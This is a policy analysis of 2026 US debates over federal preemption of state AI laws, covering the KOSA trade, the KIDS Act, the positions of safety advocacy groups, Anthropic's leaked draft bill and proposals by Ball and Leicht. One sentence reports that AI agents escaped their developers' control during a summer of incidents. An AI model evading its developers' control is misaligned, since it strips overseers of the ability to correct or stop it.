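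Workers' one direct interest in the frontier laws themselves is SB 53's protection for employees who disclose dangers. That protection should survive too, because the FRONTIER Act blocks only state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports.

But the harms-focused groups would gain nothing new. A federal audit for catastrophic risk would not require a chatbot company to protect a suicidal teenager, or an employer to explain why its software rejected an applicant. These groups would have no reason of their own to campaign for such a bill, even if they had little reason to fight it.

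Some groups might fight a narrow clause anyway. The June signers listed cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons among their concerns, and objected to states losing the power to act on those risks in future. They had watched companies seek preemption three times in just over a year, and described the Great American AI Act as the next step in the same campaign. A group that sees each bill this way may oppose a narrow clause because it expects a broader one to follow.

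### The trade that Blackburn negotiated with the White House

PYMNTS, citing the Washington Post, reported that White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios had already talked to Scalise and House Speaker Mike Johnson about combining preemption with children's legislation. They considered adding the NO FAKES Act, a bill against AI replicas, to win Blackburn's support.

By 8 June 2026 Blackburn was leading the negotiations, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Her office said the package would contain:

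- **The Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA).** It would impose a duty of care, meaning that online platforms must take reasonable steps to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders, sexual exploitation and compulsive use.
- **The NO FAKES Act.** It would give people a federal right over their voice and likeness, let them sue over unauthorised copies, and make platforms remove such copies after a complaint.
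- **Age verification.** Reports pointed to the App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores check every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app.

Blackburn opposed the moratorium in 2025, arguing that Congress could not block the states from protecting people until it had passed laws like KOSA, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. A package that included KOSA would meet that condition.

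She also had political reasons to seek a deal. Zweifel-Keegan noted in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that she was running for governor of Tennessee and wanted Trump's endorsement. The White House needed her support too, and could not take it for granted because she had agreed a compromise on the moratorium with Cruz and abandoned it a day later.

That same week, White House officials briefed American Principles Project, the Ethics and Public Policy Center, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network. The first three are conservative. Zweifel-Keegan wrote that officials also met industry representatives, reportedly including Apple, Meta, Google and xAI.

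*Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) gave the fullest account of the briefing. Officials presented five points: one about KOSA, two about preempting state AI laws, and two about app stores and app developers. Some of the preemption discussed went well beyond what Blackburn described and would have displaced all state social media protections, including age verification and parental consent, and state versions of the GUARD Act, a federal bill to protect minors from chatbots. A White House official told Mitchell that the meeting was preliminary and that the White House had no position on these proposals.

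### What "subject-matter" preemption would remove

Blackburn's spokesperson, Audrey Cook, said the package would not preempt all laws on AI or child safety. It would only stop states "from legislating on the same subject matter addressed in the package", according to *White House's new push to block state AI* (2026). But preempting by subject matter could remove much more state law than one-to-one preemption would.

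Suppose a state bans apps from sending notifications to minors at night. KOSA would require reasonable care in designing features that might harm minors, but it might not ban those notifications. If it did not, the state ban would survive under a one-to-one clause because federal law would have no equivalent. Under subject-matter preemption, a company could argue that the state ban must fall because both laws concern the design of apps for minors. The outcome would depend on how the package defined its subjects, and the negotiators had not published a text.

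Subject-matter preemption also means that each federal protection added to the package could displace state laws on the same subject. According to Mitchell, family groups wanted the package to include the GUARD Act. That would make chatbots for minors one of the package's subjects, and states might then lose laws such as SB 243.

KOSA has the same problem. The Senate bill on its own would let states enact stronger protections, but as part of the package it could become a reason to block them.

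The table compares Blackburn's version with a clause covering state AI laws in general, which is what broad preemption might have looked like if its supporters in the White House had prevailed.

| Group | New federal protection | At risk under subject-matter preemption | Also at risk under broad preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-safety groups | Duty of care and age verification | State laws on platform design and app stores | State chatbot laws |
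| Artists | Right over voice and likeness | State replica laws, such as the ELVIS Act | Training-data disclosure under AB 2013 |
| Consumer groups | Little, apart from the protections above | Little of their own | AB 2013 and SB 942 |
| Civil-rights groups | None on discrimination | Little or nothing | SB 189 and similar laws |
| Unions outside the arts | None on work | Little or nothing | State rules on automated hiring |
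| Safety advocates | None on catastrophic risk | Little or nothing | SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 |

Under Blackburn's version, safety advocates would have kept their state laws, because nothing in the package concerned catastrophic risk. But they would have lost some bargaining power, because companies that got even part of the preemption they wanted through children's legislation would have had less reason to accept federal audits in exchange for the rest. Axios took the talks as a sign that Congress was unlikely to make AI policy this session through the Great American AI Act, which included those audits.

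If broad preemption had prevailed, safety advocates and civil-rights groups would have lost state laws and received nothing in return. Keeping those laws depended partly on child-safety groups refusing a generous offer.

### Why the trade met resistance

Child-safety groups were uneasy about it. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies said that the wording on preemption would "make or break the deal". He told Mitchell that some people in the White House still wanted the broadest possible preemption and that his institute would oppose any bill that preempted more than it protected. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* also reported that the White House was divided over how far any deal should reach.

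Meta added to the suspicion by reportedly dropping its opposition to the package, partly because of the preemption and partly because the App Store Accountability Act might shift some responsibility for children's safety to Apple and Google. An advocate who had worked on KOSA told Mitchell that they would probably not want a version acceptable to Meta. That inference is reasonable, but Meta may have valued the other parts of the package enough to tolerate a strong KOSA.

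Some supporters of preemption also disliked the trade. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that had favoured the 2025 moratorium, warned in *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI Deepfakes and Children's Safety* (2026) that combining the issues could sabotage all of them. Loesel (2026), in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, objected on free-speech grounds. He expected that KOSA would make platforms suppress lawful posts and that age checks would force adults to identify themselves. He also thought the administration would be conceding too much for preemption that was narrow and still undefined.

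Civil-rights advocates had their own doubts about KOSA. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, feared that officials could use it against LGBTQ+ young people, according to his office's *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission would help decide how platforms must protect minors, and Markey accused the current commission of targeting transgender children. Groups that share this concern might see the package's main benefit as a loss.

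### The House's rival bill and the outcome

House leaders took a different course. On 29 June the House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117, and Politico's *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026) reported that the bill left out any preemption of state AI laws. The bill, a compromise between the two parties, replaced an earlier version that a bipartisan group of attorneys general had opposed in May.

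The new version would displace a state law only where the two conflict, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). For example, a state could probably still give parents more control over a child's account than federal law requires. But it could not bar gaming platforms from limiting a user's spending, because the federal bill requires such controls. The bill also expressly preserves ordinary lawsuits over defective products and state laws that give minors greater protection.

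Senators still objected to its effect on the states. Cantwell claimed that its language would have prevented landmark lawsuits against social media companies, and KOSA's Democratic co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, wanted no preemption at all, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, answered that the clause was meant to protect stronger state laws. The Congressional Research Service's reading supports Pallone, but those laws still face some risk because courts can also find a conflict when a state law obstructs a federal law's purposes.

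The larger dispute was over the duty of care. The House version of KOSA would require platforms to keep reasonable policies for dealing with certain harms, while the Senate version would require reasonable care in designing the product. A platform could more easily satisfy the House rule without changing features such as endless scrolling. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026) reported that Blackburn called the House version "toothless".

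On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Senate version of KOSA by voice vote as a standalone bill, which by then had 75 co-sponsors. The committee also approved bills on parental controls for chatbots, chatbots' use of minors' data, and AI toys. A bill to make pornography sites verify ages stalled because too few senators were present. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Meta, had written to oppose KOSA. Its opposition fits the suspicion that Meta's reported change of mind depended on what else was in the package, although a trade association does not always speak for each member.

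Civil-rights groups were still not part of the bargain. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven partners complained that the committee's bills set no enforceable federal rules on AI transparency or discrimination. The bills would extend some privacy protections to minors but not to adults.

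The committee's vote sent KOSA to the Senate floor, but lawmakers still had to settle their differences with the House (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). At that point, the trade had neither given child-safety groups a new law nor preempted any state law.

### Principle or price?

Common Sense Media comes closest to opposing preemption on principle. In its *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026), founder James Steyer "fundamentally" disagreed with the White House's proposal to preempt state AI safety laws, though he accepted that Congress could set a floor. In a joint letter with Encode, Fairplay, the Young People's Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the group welcomed federal action but not "at the expense of states' constitutional authority", an objection that applies equally to SB 53 and to a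 chatbot law.

ParentsSOS, a group of bereaved parents, took a similar position on KOSA, the bill they wanted most. In July 2026 the group asked senators to take up the bill unchanged, with both its duty of care and its protection for state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This is better evidence than a general statement about states' rights, because these parents had something to gain from a trade. But KOSA already had broad support in the Senate, so they may have thought they could get it without giving anything up.

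Other groups have more or less said what they would want in return for accepting preemption. Jon Schweppe of American Principles Project said "We just have to make deals", and listed age verification and protection from chatbots among the things his side could win. Cochrane's condition is that preemption should reach only as far as the federal protections. The June letter also ends with a condition, that Congress leave state laws alone until it offers "far stronger protections than the state laws on each area it would erase".

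The National Center on Sexual Exploitation shows that one group can hold both attitudes. It signed the joint letter on constitutional authority and the June letter, but it also attended the White House briefing on the trade. Attending didn't commit the center to anything, but it suggests that the center wanted to hear the offer.

On balance, the evidence suggests that most of these groups would accept preemption if they got enough in return, but they want federal protections on the same subject as the state laws they would lose. A federal audit for catastrophic risk would not make up for a weaker chatbot law for Fairplay, and KOSA would not make up for the loss of SB 189 for civil-rights groups.

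Preempting frontier safety laws could meet the June signers' condition more easily, because a federal law could replace them with stronger rules on the same subject. The Great American AI Act would go further than SB 53 on audits and penalties, but not as far on whistleblowers. To meet the condition, it would also have to stop preempting AB 2013 and other laws that it does not replace.

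## Which AI safety groups would accept frontier-only preemption, and on what terms?

Anthropic and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) have been willing to give up state frontier safety laws in return for a strong federal law, as long as most other state AI laws survived. Six advocacy groups have instead asked for a federal floor that states could exceed, even on frontier safety. Bullock predicted that a clearly one-to-one clause would win over most safety advocates, or at least end their opposition, but later public statements only partly support that prediction.

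| Body | Would it give up state frontier safety laws? | Must other state AI laws survive? | Main reason it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | No | Yes | Principle: states act when Congress stalls |
| Encode | No | Yes | Principle: states' constitutional authority |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Possibly in June 2026, no in September | Yes | Federal rules on offer protect too little |
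| Secure AI Project, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Future of Life Institute | No, according to a joint letter | Yes | States' rights, and fear of weaker federal rules |
| LawAI (Bullock) | Yes, one-to-one | Yes | Strategy: broad preemption makes strong enemies |
| Anthropic | Yes, for a very strong federal law, but perhaps not since November 2026 | Yes for child safety and civil rights, unclear for consumer disclosure | Strategy: national rules can be stronger, and some in Congress want limits on regulation |

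### Six groups that want a federal floor

The six advocacy groups and fourteen other organisations set out a common position on 16 September 2026, in a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published. One of the six, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is the political arm of a research group that studies catastrophic risk. The signatories wrote after a summer in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control, and they wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits. On preemption, they asked Congress for "a strong floor" that would leave states free to add rules.

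This letter is better evidence of how these groups view frontier-only preemption than the campaign against the 2025 moratorium, when a group could oppose preemption simply to save chatbot laws. The September signers were writing about a federal law on frontier risk, and they still wanted states to be able to go further. They wrote eight weeks after Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would preempt state rules only on catastrophic risk.

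They also warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signers were probably arguing against weak bills, not offering to give up state laws for a strong one. The wording alone would leave room for that trade, but their minimum terms included the floor.

The joint letter is the best evidence of where the Secure AI Project, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute stand. Statements from the individual groups would be stronger evidence, because groups often sign wording they would not have chosen. Two of them have records that fit the joint letter. The Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, one of the laws a frontier-only clause would remove, and the Future of Life Institute signed the June 2025 letter that rejected the Blackburn–Cruz carve-outs.

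ARI has taken a firm position in its own name. Its president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman who also leads a network of political committees that support AI safety. Transformer reported that in March 2026 Carson called the White House framework "230 on testosterone", a reference to Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability. In June he called the preemption in the Great American AI Act a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. He objected that the draft turned the current floor into a federal ceiling, and said state lawmakers had protected families for two decades while Congress stalled. A narrower clause would not fully meet his objection, because even a one-to-one clause sets a ceiling for the duties it covers.

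It would answer most of ARI's other objections. ARI's longer case against the draft was about workers, children and civil rights, and few of the laws involved deal with catastrophic risk. The week the draft came out, ARI also ran adverts in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, urging her to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation". That phrase fits the 2025 moratorium better than the draft, which exempted state rules on deployment.

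Encode's position has changed little. It helped lead the campaign against the moratorium in May 2025, defended the states' constitutional authority in its joint letter with child-safety groups, and signed the September letter. It does not appear to have named any federal terms on which it would give up SB 53.

None of the six groups gives loyalty to allies as its reason. ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI defend child-safety and consumer laws by arguing that they protect people. Loyalty may matter more in private, since a group that opposed a bill mainly to keep its allies would have little reason to say so.

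### The terms Bullock and Anthropic would accept

Bullock would accept one-to-one preemption on catastrophic-risk audits, transparency and incident reporting. He would spare other laws partly for strategic reasons. He argues that it makes no political sense to preempt laws with powerful supporters, such as child-safety laws aimed at developers, in exchange for a bill that does nothing for children. He also worries that Congress passes laws so rarely that broad preemption could leave the country with 2026 rules long after the risks had grown.

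For these reasons, he judged that the June draft, as written, would do more harm than good, although he admired its federal rules. He was nearly as critical of groups that rejected it outright. He expects that, without a statute, the executive branch will deal with dangerous models case by case and on doubtful legal authority. LawAI published his argument as commentary, so it may not be the institute's position.

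Anthropic's terms have become more demanding. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones but did not want to wait for "consensus in Washington". In June 2026 it asked Congress not to block state rules without first passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). The same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that measures such as transparency laws, which had once seemed to be all that was possible, were not enough (Amodei, 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*). By that standard, a federal copy of SB 53 would be too little to accept in exchange for preemption.

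In October, Politico published a leaked, confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the draft would preempt state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. Its effect on consumer laws is less clear, because a clause on "public disclosure" might preempt AB 2013, the training-data law, unless the wording covered only safety testing.

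Within days Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wanted any preemption to be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and to come only in return for a "very strong federal standard". He said states would keep their laws on children and whistleblowers and their common law on liability, and ambiguous wording would favour the states. He also promised to clarify that states could help set standards for independent evaluators and could regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

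Cimino's reasons were strategic. He thought national rules could be stronger and broader than state rules, and pointed to nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as areas where Congress already preempts state law. He also noted that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing an AI law that put no limit on regulation. Unlike the advocacy groups, Anthropic would also benefit directly, because one set of rules would be easier for it to follow than several.

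Anthropic may have stopped asking for preemption by the end of November. On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel to a September essay that had called for slower AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summed up its approach as "a federal floor, not a ceiling". If that summary is right, Anthropic wanted much the same scope as the six advocacy groups by the end of the year.

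The timing would fit Cimino's strategic reasoning. Democrats had just won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027, so a bill's supporters would have less need to offer preemption to win Republican votes. They would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Does the evidence support Bullock's prediction?

Bullock thought the Great American AI Act would remove far more than state frontier safety laws. If the sponsors could clearly show otherwise, he expected an "overwhelming majority" of the safety community to support the bill or become neutral. He expected the same of other opponents, including child-safety advocates. He made this prediction before the FRONTIER Act existed.

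The Alliance for Secure AI's response to the June draft supports him more than it first appears to. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, opposed the preemption clause but praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control. His condition was that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He complained that states had done more than the draft on child safety and consumer protection, Roll Call reported. Neither of those areas is frontier safety. A clause that left state laws in those areas alone and replaced SB 53 with something stronger would come close to meeting his condition.

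The Alliance's terms then became stricter. Two weeks later it signed the Demand Progress letter, which asked for "far stronger" federal protections in return for any preemption. In September it signed the letter asking for a floor. It may have changed its mind after the summer's incidents, or it may have accepted other groups' wording to maintain a common front.

The reaction to Anthropic's leaked draft is the closest thing to a test of whether safety groups would accept narrow preemption, because the draft spared child-safety and civil-rights laws. Safety advocates attacked it anyway, and Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said it made him "viscerally angry". Taken alone, this suggests that a narrow clause would not be enough to win their support.

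But the main complaints Stanciuc described were about the federal rules. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act because evaluators could certify themselves and the government would find it much harder to block a dangerous model. Bullock objected that the draft did not license auditors. He also sees this weakness in Illinois's law, so Congress would have replaced that state's audit rule with one that had a similar fault.

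Critics repeatedly cited the FRONTIER Act as the better bill, even though it would preempt the same three kinds of state duty. This suggests they did not think preempting state frontier laws was always wrong, which supports Bullock, although they may have preferred the Act without wanting either bill to pass.

The leaked draft was also an imperfect example of one-to-one preemption. Anthropic admitted that the wording was "not precise enough", and Cimino's promise to protect state rules on shutdown suggests that the original might have threatened them. Because the federal rules were weak and the clause was unclear, the backlash doesn't show how the same people would react to strong rules and a precise clause.

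The September letter is the strongest evidence against the prediction. Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, two groups that work on child safety, signed it alongside the safety advocates, as did Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. The signers put chatbot safeguards on a separate list of measures that deserved Congress's attention. The child-safety groups were therefore willing to back a frontier safety law without child protections, but they wanted states to remain free to go further.

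The letter provides less evidence on Bullock's wider claim about other opponents, because no union and no group that works mainly on civil rights signed it.

A floor and a strict one-to-one clause differ fairly little. Under either, states could still create new kinds of duty, such as having a shutdown mechanism. Under a one-to-one clause, however, the six groups would give up the states' power to make stricter versions of the federal duties. Even if Congress copied the strictest state version of each rule, states could not tighten those rules later.

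Attitudes may also have changed since Bullock wrote, so a law that would have satisfied many safety advocates in June might have disappointed them by autumn. Mowshowitz, a commentator who wants strict rules on frontier AI, argued in October that the attack on Hugging Face had shifted power towards people worried about catastrophic risk. He thought the leaked draft fell short of a "very strong federal standard", and said he would now reject the kind of compromise it represented even on good terms.

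Bullock was probably right that a one-to-one clause would remove most of the objections safety advocates raised in June, but he was too confident that they had no others. Active support from a large majority looks unlikely while the six groups ask for a floor. Neutrality is more plausible, since a group can prefer a floor and still decide that a strong federal law with a narrow clause is not worth opposing.

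### Why Encode has a harder choice

A group concerned only with catastrophic risk can judge a frontier-only clause mainly by comparing the new federal safety rules with the state rules the clause would override. Encode also campaigns to protect children from AI, so it has to consider how the clause might affect state child-protection laws too.

Suppose Congress offered strict federal audits, but lawyers saw a one-in-five chance that courts would extend the preemption clause to some chatbot laws. If courts did so, a group that worked only on catastrophic risk might lose allies but none of the laws it cares about, while Encode would lose protections of the kind it organised the May 2025 letter to defend. Encode therefore has more reason to insist on a clearly worded clause, even in exchange for somewhat weaker audits.

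Encode has also argued for both causes that states must be free to act because companies can stall bills in Congress. If Encode agreed to remove SB 53, companies could cite this the next time they tried to remove a chatbot law. Encode could answer that it had agreed only to replace a state law with a stronger federal one. That answer would be convincing if the clause were one-to-one, but much less so if the federal law were weak.

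The two causes can also conflict when Congress offers child safety measures. A group focused on catastrophic risk had no reason to want Blackburn's June 2026 package. Encode might have gained from it on child safety but lost bargaining power over federal audits.

Of the deals that include preemption, one with a strict one-to-one clause would therefore suit Encode best, because it could get the audits without giving up children's protections. Encode's support could also make child-safety groups more likely to back the bill. Those that led the May 2025 letter with Encode would have more reason to trust its judgement that a clause was safe than to trust a group they had never worked with.

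## Is a federal deal worth the loss of allies?

Most safety groups have stayed with their allies and asked for a federal floor. In October 2025, two policy writers proposed preemption deals instead. Dean Ball, who had worked in the Trump administration, drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which paired transparency rules for large developers with preemption in areas that matter mostly to harms-focused groups. A week later, Anton Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, urged safety advocates to seek a similar deal with stronger safety rules. He expected their alliance with harms-focused groups to win them few laws on frontier risk.

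### What Ball proposed

Ball explained his bill in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter. Large developers would have to publish two documents:

- **A safety framework.** Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years would explain how they test for catastrophic risk, how they reduce it and when they would stop training or releasing a model.
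- **A model specification.** This describes how a company intends its model to behave. Developers with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States would publish one if minors might use their products, as would anyone who makes a language model mainly for children. An annex would describe protections for minors.

The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both duties. Ball acknowledged that most frontier developers already write safety frameworks, and he considered publishing them a modest thing to ask in return for three years of preemption. His bill required a company's framework to say when and how the company would use independent evaluators, but it did not require outside audits.

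In return, states could not for three years impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. Ball defined these areas broadly. Disclosure included safety assessments, so the bill would probably have displaced the publishing duties in SB 53. Mental health included compulsive use and the risk of self-harm, which are the main subjects of state chatbot laws. Outside audits were not on the list, so states might still have been able to require them.

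The bill limited this preemption by activity as well as by subject. It would remove a state duty only to the extent that the duty regulated the development, training, evaluation or release of a model. States could still regulate companies that offer or use AI systems and apply their general consumer-protection and civil-rights laws. For example, an employer using hiring software would still have to follow a state's rules on automated decisions. But a state probably could not bar a developer from releasing a model to minors until the model passed a self-harm test, because that rule would regulate evaluation and release.

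The transparency duties would be permanent, while the preemption would expire. That is better for safety advocates than the Great American AI Act, under which the federal duties would expire too. Harms-focused groups would get much less. Parents would learn from the annex on minors what a company does to protect children, but the annex would not require any particular protections. Hyperdimensional says explicitly that the law would be neutral on how models should behave.

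Ball argued for a pause because Americans do not yet agree on what the rules should be. He feared that many state laws would slow the technology even if they did not conflict. In the meantime, people harmed by AI could sue under the common law. He thought this would work better for AI than it has for social media, because Section 230 has shielded online platforms from many such lawsuits. He conceded that his choice of areas to preempt was imperfect.

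### Why Leicht would trade more than frontier laws

Leicht expected that as voters met AI in daily life, they would worry mainly about their jobs and their children, and that politicians would take up those concerns. He saw no comparable public concern about catastrophic risk, and he doubted that near-disasters or campaigning would create enough of it.

If he was right, the alliance of 2025 was worth less than it seemed. Child-safety groups and unions had easily united against the moratorium. Passing a new law is harder, since each group has its own priorities. A union worried about automation has little reason to push for audits for biological weapons when it could support a bill only about jobs.

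Safety advocates might instead hope to add a clause to a popular bill, for example one that gives CAISI more power as part of a child-safety law. Leicht doubted that such clauses would survive the final negotiations. If dropping the clause would win over the industry or a hesitant lawmaker, child-safety groups would have to risk their own bill to keep the clause, and he saw few signs that they would.

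Leicht expected super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, to make this worse. One network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with $100 million and backing from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Fortune (2025) reported. Leicht thought the network could not defeat a popular child-safety bill, but could get lawmakers to remove a frontier clause that few voters cared about. It could also warn congressional offices not to meet safety groups. Allies might then decide that safety groups attracted trouble and stop inviting them to planning calls.

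Donors who support AI safety could pay for a rival network, but Leicht thought it could not protect every lawmaker Leading the Future might threaten. Some lawmakers would prefer to keep AI money out of their races, whichever side was likely to win.

Leicht advised safety advocates to make a deal before the November 2026 elections. He expected growing public worry to weaken accelerationists, which gave them a reason to bargain too. A Democratic Congress could not take office until January 2027. By then, he thought, AI would be a more partisan subject, and a bill with only Democratic support would still fail in the Senate.

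Leicht wanted a deal that went well beyond frontier-only preemption. Congress would preempt state laws on frontier safety and on some other subjects likely to produce a burdensome patchwork. In exchange, it would pass stronger safety rules than Ball's. Leicht thought a federal copy of SB 53 would not be worth the risk to the alliance, and suggested light testing before release or some regulation of the companies themselves.

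Safety advocates would also have to stop asking for protections against present harms in the same bill, because those protections would make the deal less attractive to accelerationists. This is the hardest part for their allies to accept. Groups focused on present harms would lose state laws, and safety advocates would have agreed in advance not to seek replacements in the deal. Leicht suggested that Congress could address some of these concerns separately, for example in a child-safety bill.

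Allies might do little to pass frontier rules, for the reasons Leicht gives, but it does not follow that they would do little to stop a bill that took away their own laws. Leicht expected child-safety groups and unions to grow more powerful, and the campaign against the moratorium had just shown that they could help block a bill. He also acknowledged that lawmakers might notice what was happening and resist.

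### How allies could make a deal costly

Without formally breaking with a safety group over a deal, allies can stop sharing information with it, which is their easiest response. Groups that work together tell one another which lawmakers are wavering and what a new draft says. Such information mattered in 2025, when critics had only a couple of days to respond to the Blackburn–Cruz compromise. A safety group that had agreed to preempt state laws its ally wanted to keep might no longer get early notice of new clauses.

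Unions and child-safety groups could also withhold help on later bills. A federal safety law would need money for CAISI every year, and supporters to defend it if companies tried to weaken it. If it expired after three years, as the Great American AI Act would, safety advocates would have to win the votes again. These groups could oppose the advocates or do nothing.

A deal would also end favours that groups now do for one another. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), for example, hosts the letter in which state lawmakers objected to the Great American AI Act on behalf of children, workers, artists and consumers. Safety groups that help in this way can reasonably expect some help in return, but not much if they then support preempting state laws on the same subjects.

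Even a failed attempt could bring some of these penalties, because allies would have learned that safety advocates were willing to trade. Leicht admits that if safety advocates show they are willing to negotiate and talks then collapse, "they'll pay a price within their coalition". He also sees possible benefits in failure, since the two sides would have opened a line of communication and accelerationists might stop treating safety groups as their main enemies.

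Allies might not punish safety groups for long, because they would want the groups' money and expertise in the next fight against a broad moratorium, and a lasting split would hurt both sides. A group that already gets little help from allies also has less to lose. But a deal could directly harm people who would lose the protection of a state law, and a safety advocate who cares about that harm should count it even if every ally forgave the deal.

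### Would secrecy reduce the cost?

Leicht advised both sides to begin quietly. Researchers and groups with few ties to the coalition could signal they were open to a deal and work out the details. Groups with closer ties would never have to endorse it, and could voice mild reservations in public while telling congressional offices they would not fight it. He thought accelerationists had accepted SB 53 in much the same way. He expected this quiet approach to strain both sides' relations with their allies, but less than an open break would.

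Secrecy would help most if the talks failed early, because allies who never heard about them would have nothing to punish. Many exploratory talks in Congress end without a deal, so advocates have little reason to start a public argument over each one.

If allies found out, however, matters would be worse, because they would learn that a safety group had considered giving up their laws and that its public objections had been a cover. They would have reason to doubt its later statements, including a truthful assurance that some new clause was safe. Leicht gave this advice in a public essay, so an ally who has read it may suspect that a group voicing only mild reservations has already agreed to the deal.

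Several such talks became public in 2026. Reporters learned of the White House's June briefing on children's legislation within days, and Politico obtained the confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in October. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that Trahan faced criticism for the preemption in her draft before she released it. These cases cannot show how often secrets get out, since talks that stay secret go unreported, but they suggest that a group should expect discovery once a text reaches many congressional offices.

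A group could keep details confidential without misleading anyone. It might tell its closest allies that it was discussing a federal bill and name the state laws it would refuse to give up. An ally might leak the news to stop the talks, but the group would not have to explain a deception afterwards.

### The case for working on child safety together

Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, published soon after Leicht's essay, makes the opposite case. Some measures that protect children also require things safety advocates want, such as testing before release and more openness from developers.

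The clearest example is AB 1064, the California children's bill that Newsom vetoed. Its original version would have required developers to have their models audited for safety. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media compared this to crash-testing a child's car seat before selling it. He thought wider use of such testing could also help address the risks of biological weapons and loss of control. He credited concern about children with making safety part of a debate that had been mainly about beating China.

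Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of technology at the London School of Economics, pointed out that adults are also vulnerable to manipulation by flattering chatbots. She favours rules on how companies design products over rules on specific harms, because design rules can also cover unforeseen dangers. Design rules would fit frontier safety better than a ban on one kind of chatbot would.

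The overlap is limited, because a test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm will not reveal whether it can help design a virus, and age checks do nothing about loss of control or cyberattacks. The stronger argument is that once a state or federal agency can license auditors and obtain a company's records for one purpose, lawmakers can more easily extend that power to another.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that he would ideally have one federal system of transparency and audits that also covers risks to children. He worried that separate laws for each risk would pull companies in different directions. His proposal conflicts with Leicht's condition that the safety rules stay narrow and leave out children's protections, so that accelerationists stay in the deal. Covering risks to children would give child-safety groups a reason to defend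 the audits.

The better approach depends on whose votes are harder to get. In a poll reported in the same article, 90% of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the technology sector. Support on that scale could help pass a joint bill, but it could equally help pass a bill about children alone, which Leicht expected lawmakers to prefer.

### Illustration: when is a deal worth trying?

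A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. The numbers here are invented. Let *p* be the chance that Congress passes the deal. Let *B* be the benefit to safety advocates if it passes, after subtracting the value of the state frontier laws they give up. Let *L* be the cost of losing allies if the deal passes, and *l* the smaller cost if it fails. Trying is worthwhile when the expected gain is greater than the expected loss:

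*p*(*B* − *L*) > (1 − *p*)*l*

If *B* is 10, *L* is 4 and *l* is 2, success brings a net gain of 6 and failure brings a loss of 2. The expected gain equals the expected loss when 6*p* = 2(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.25. With these values, trying is worthwhile for safety advocates if they think the deal has a better than one-in-four chance of passing.

A clause that spared state laws on children, consumer protection and discrimination would reduce the loss of allies' support whether the deal passed or failed. Allies would have less to resent if it passed, and a failed attempt would not have put those laws at risk. Advocates would still lose some support, because some allies object to any preemption or fear the precedent.

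| Deal | *B* | *L* | *l* | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader preemption, strong safety rules | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| One-to-one preemption, strong safety rules | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Broader preemption, weaker safety rules | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |

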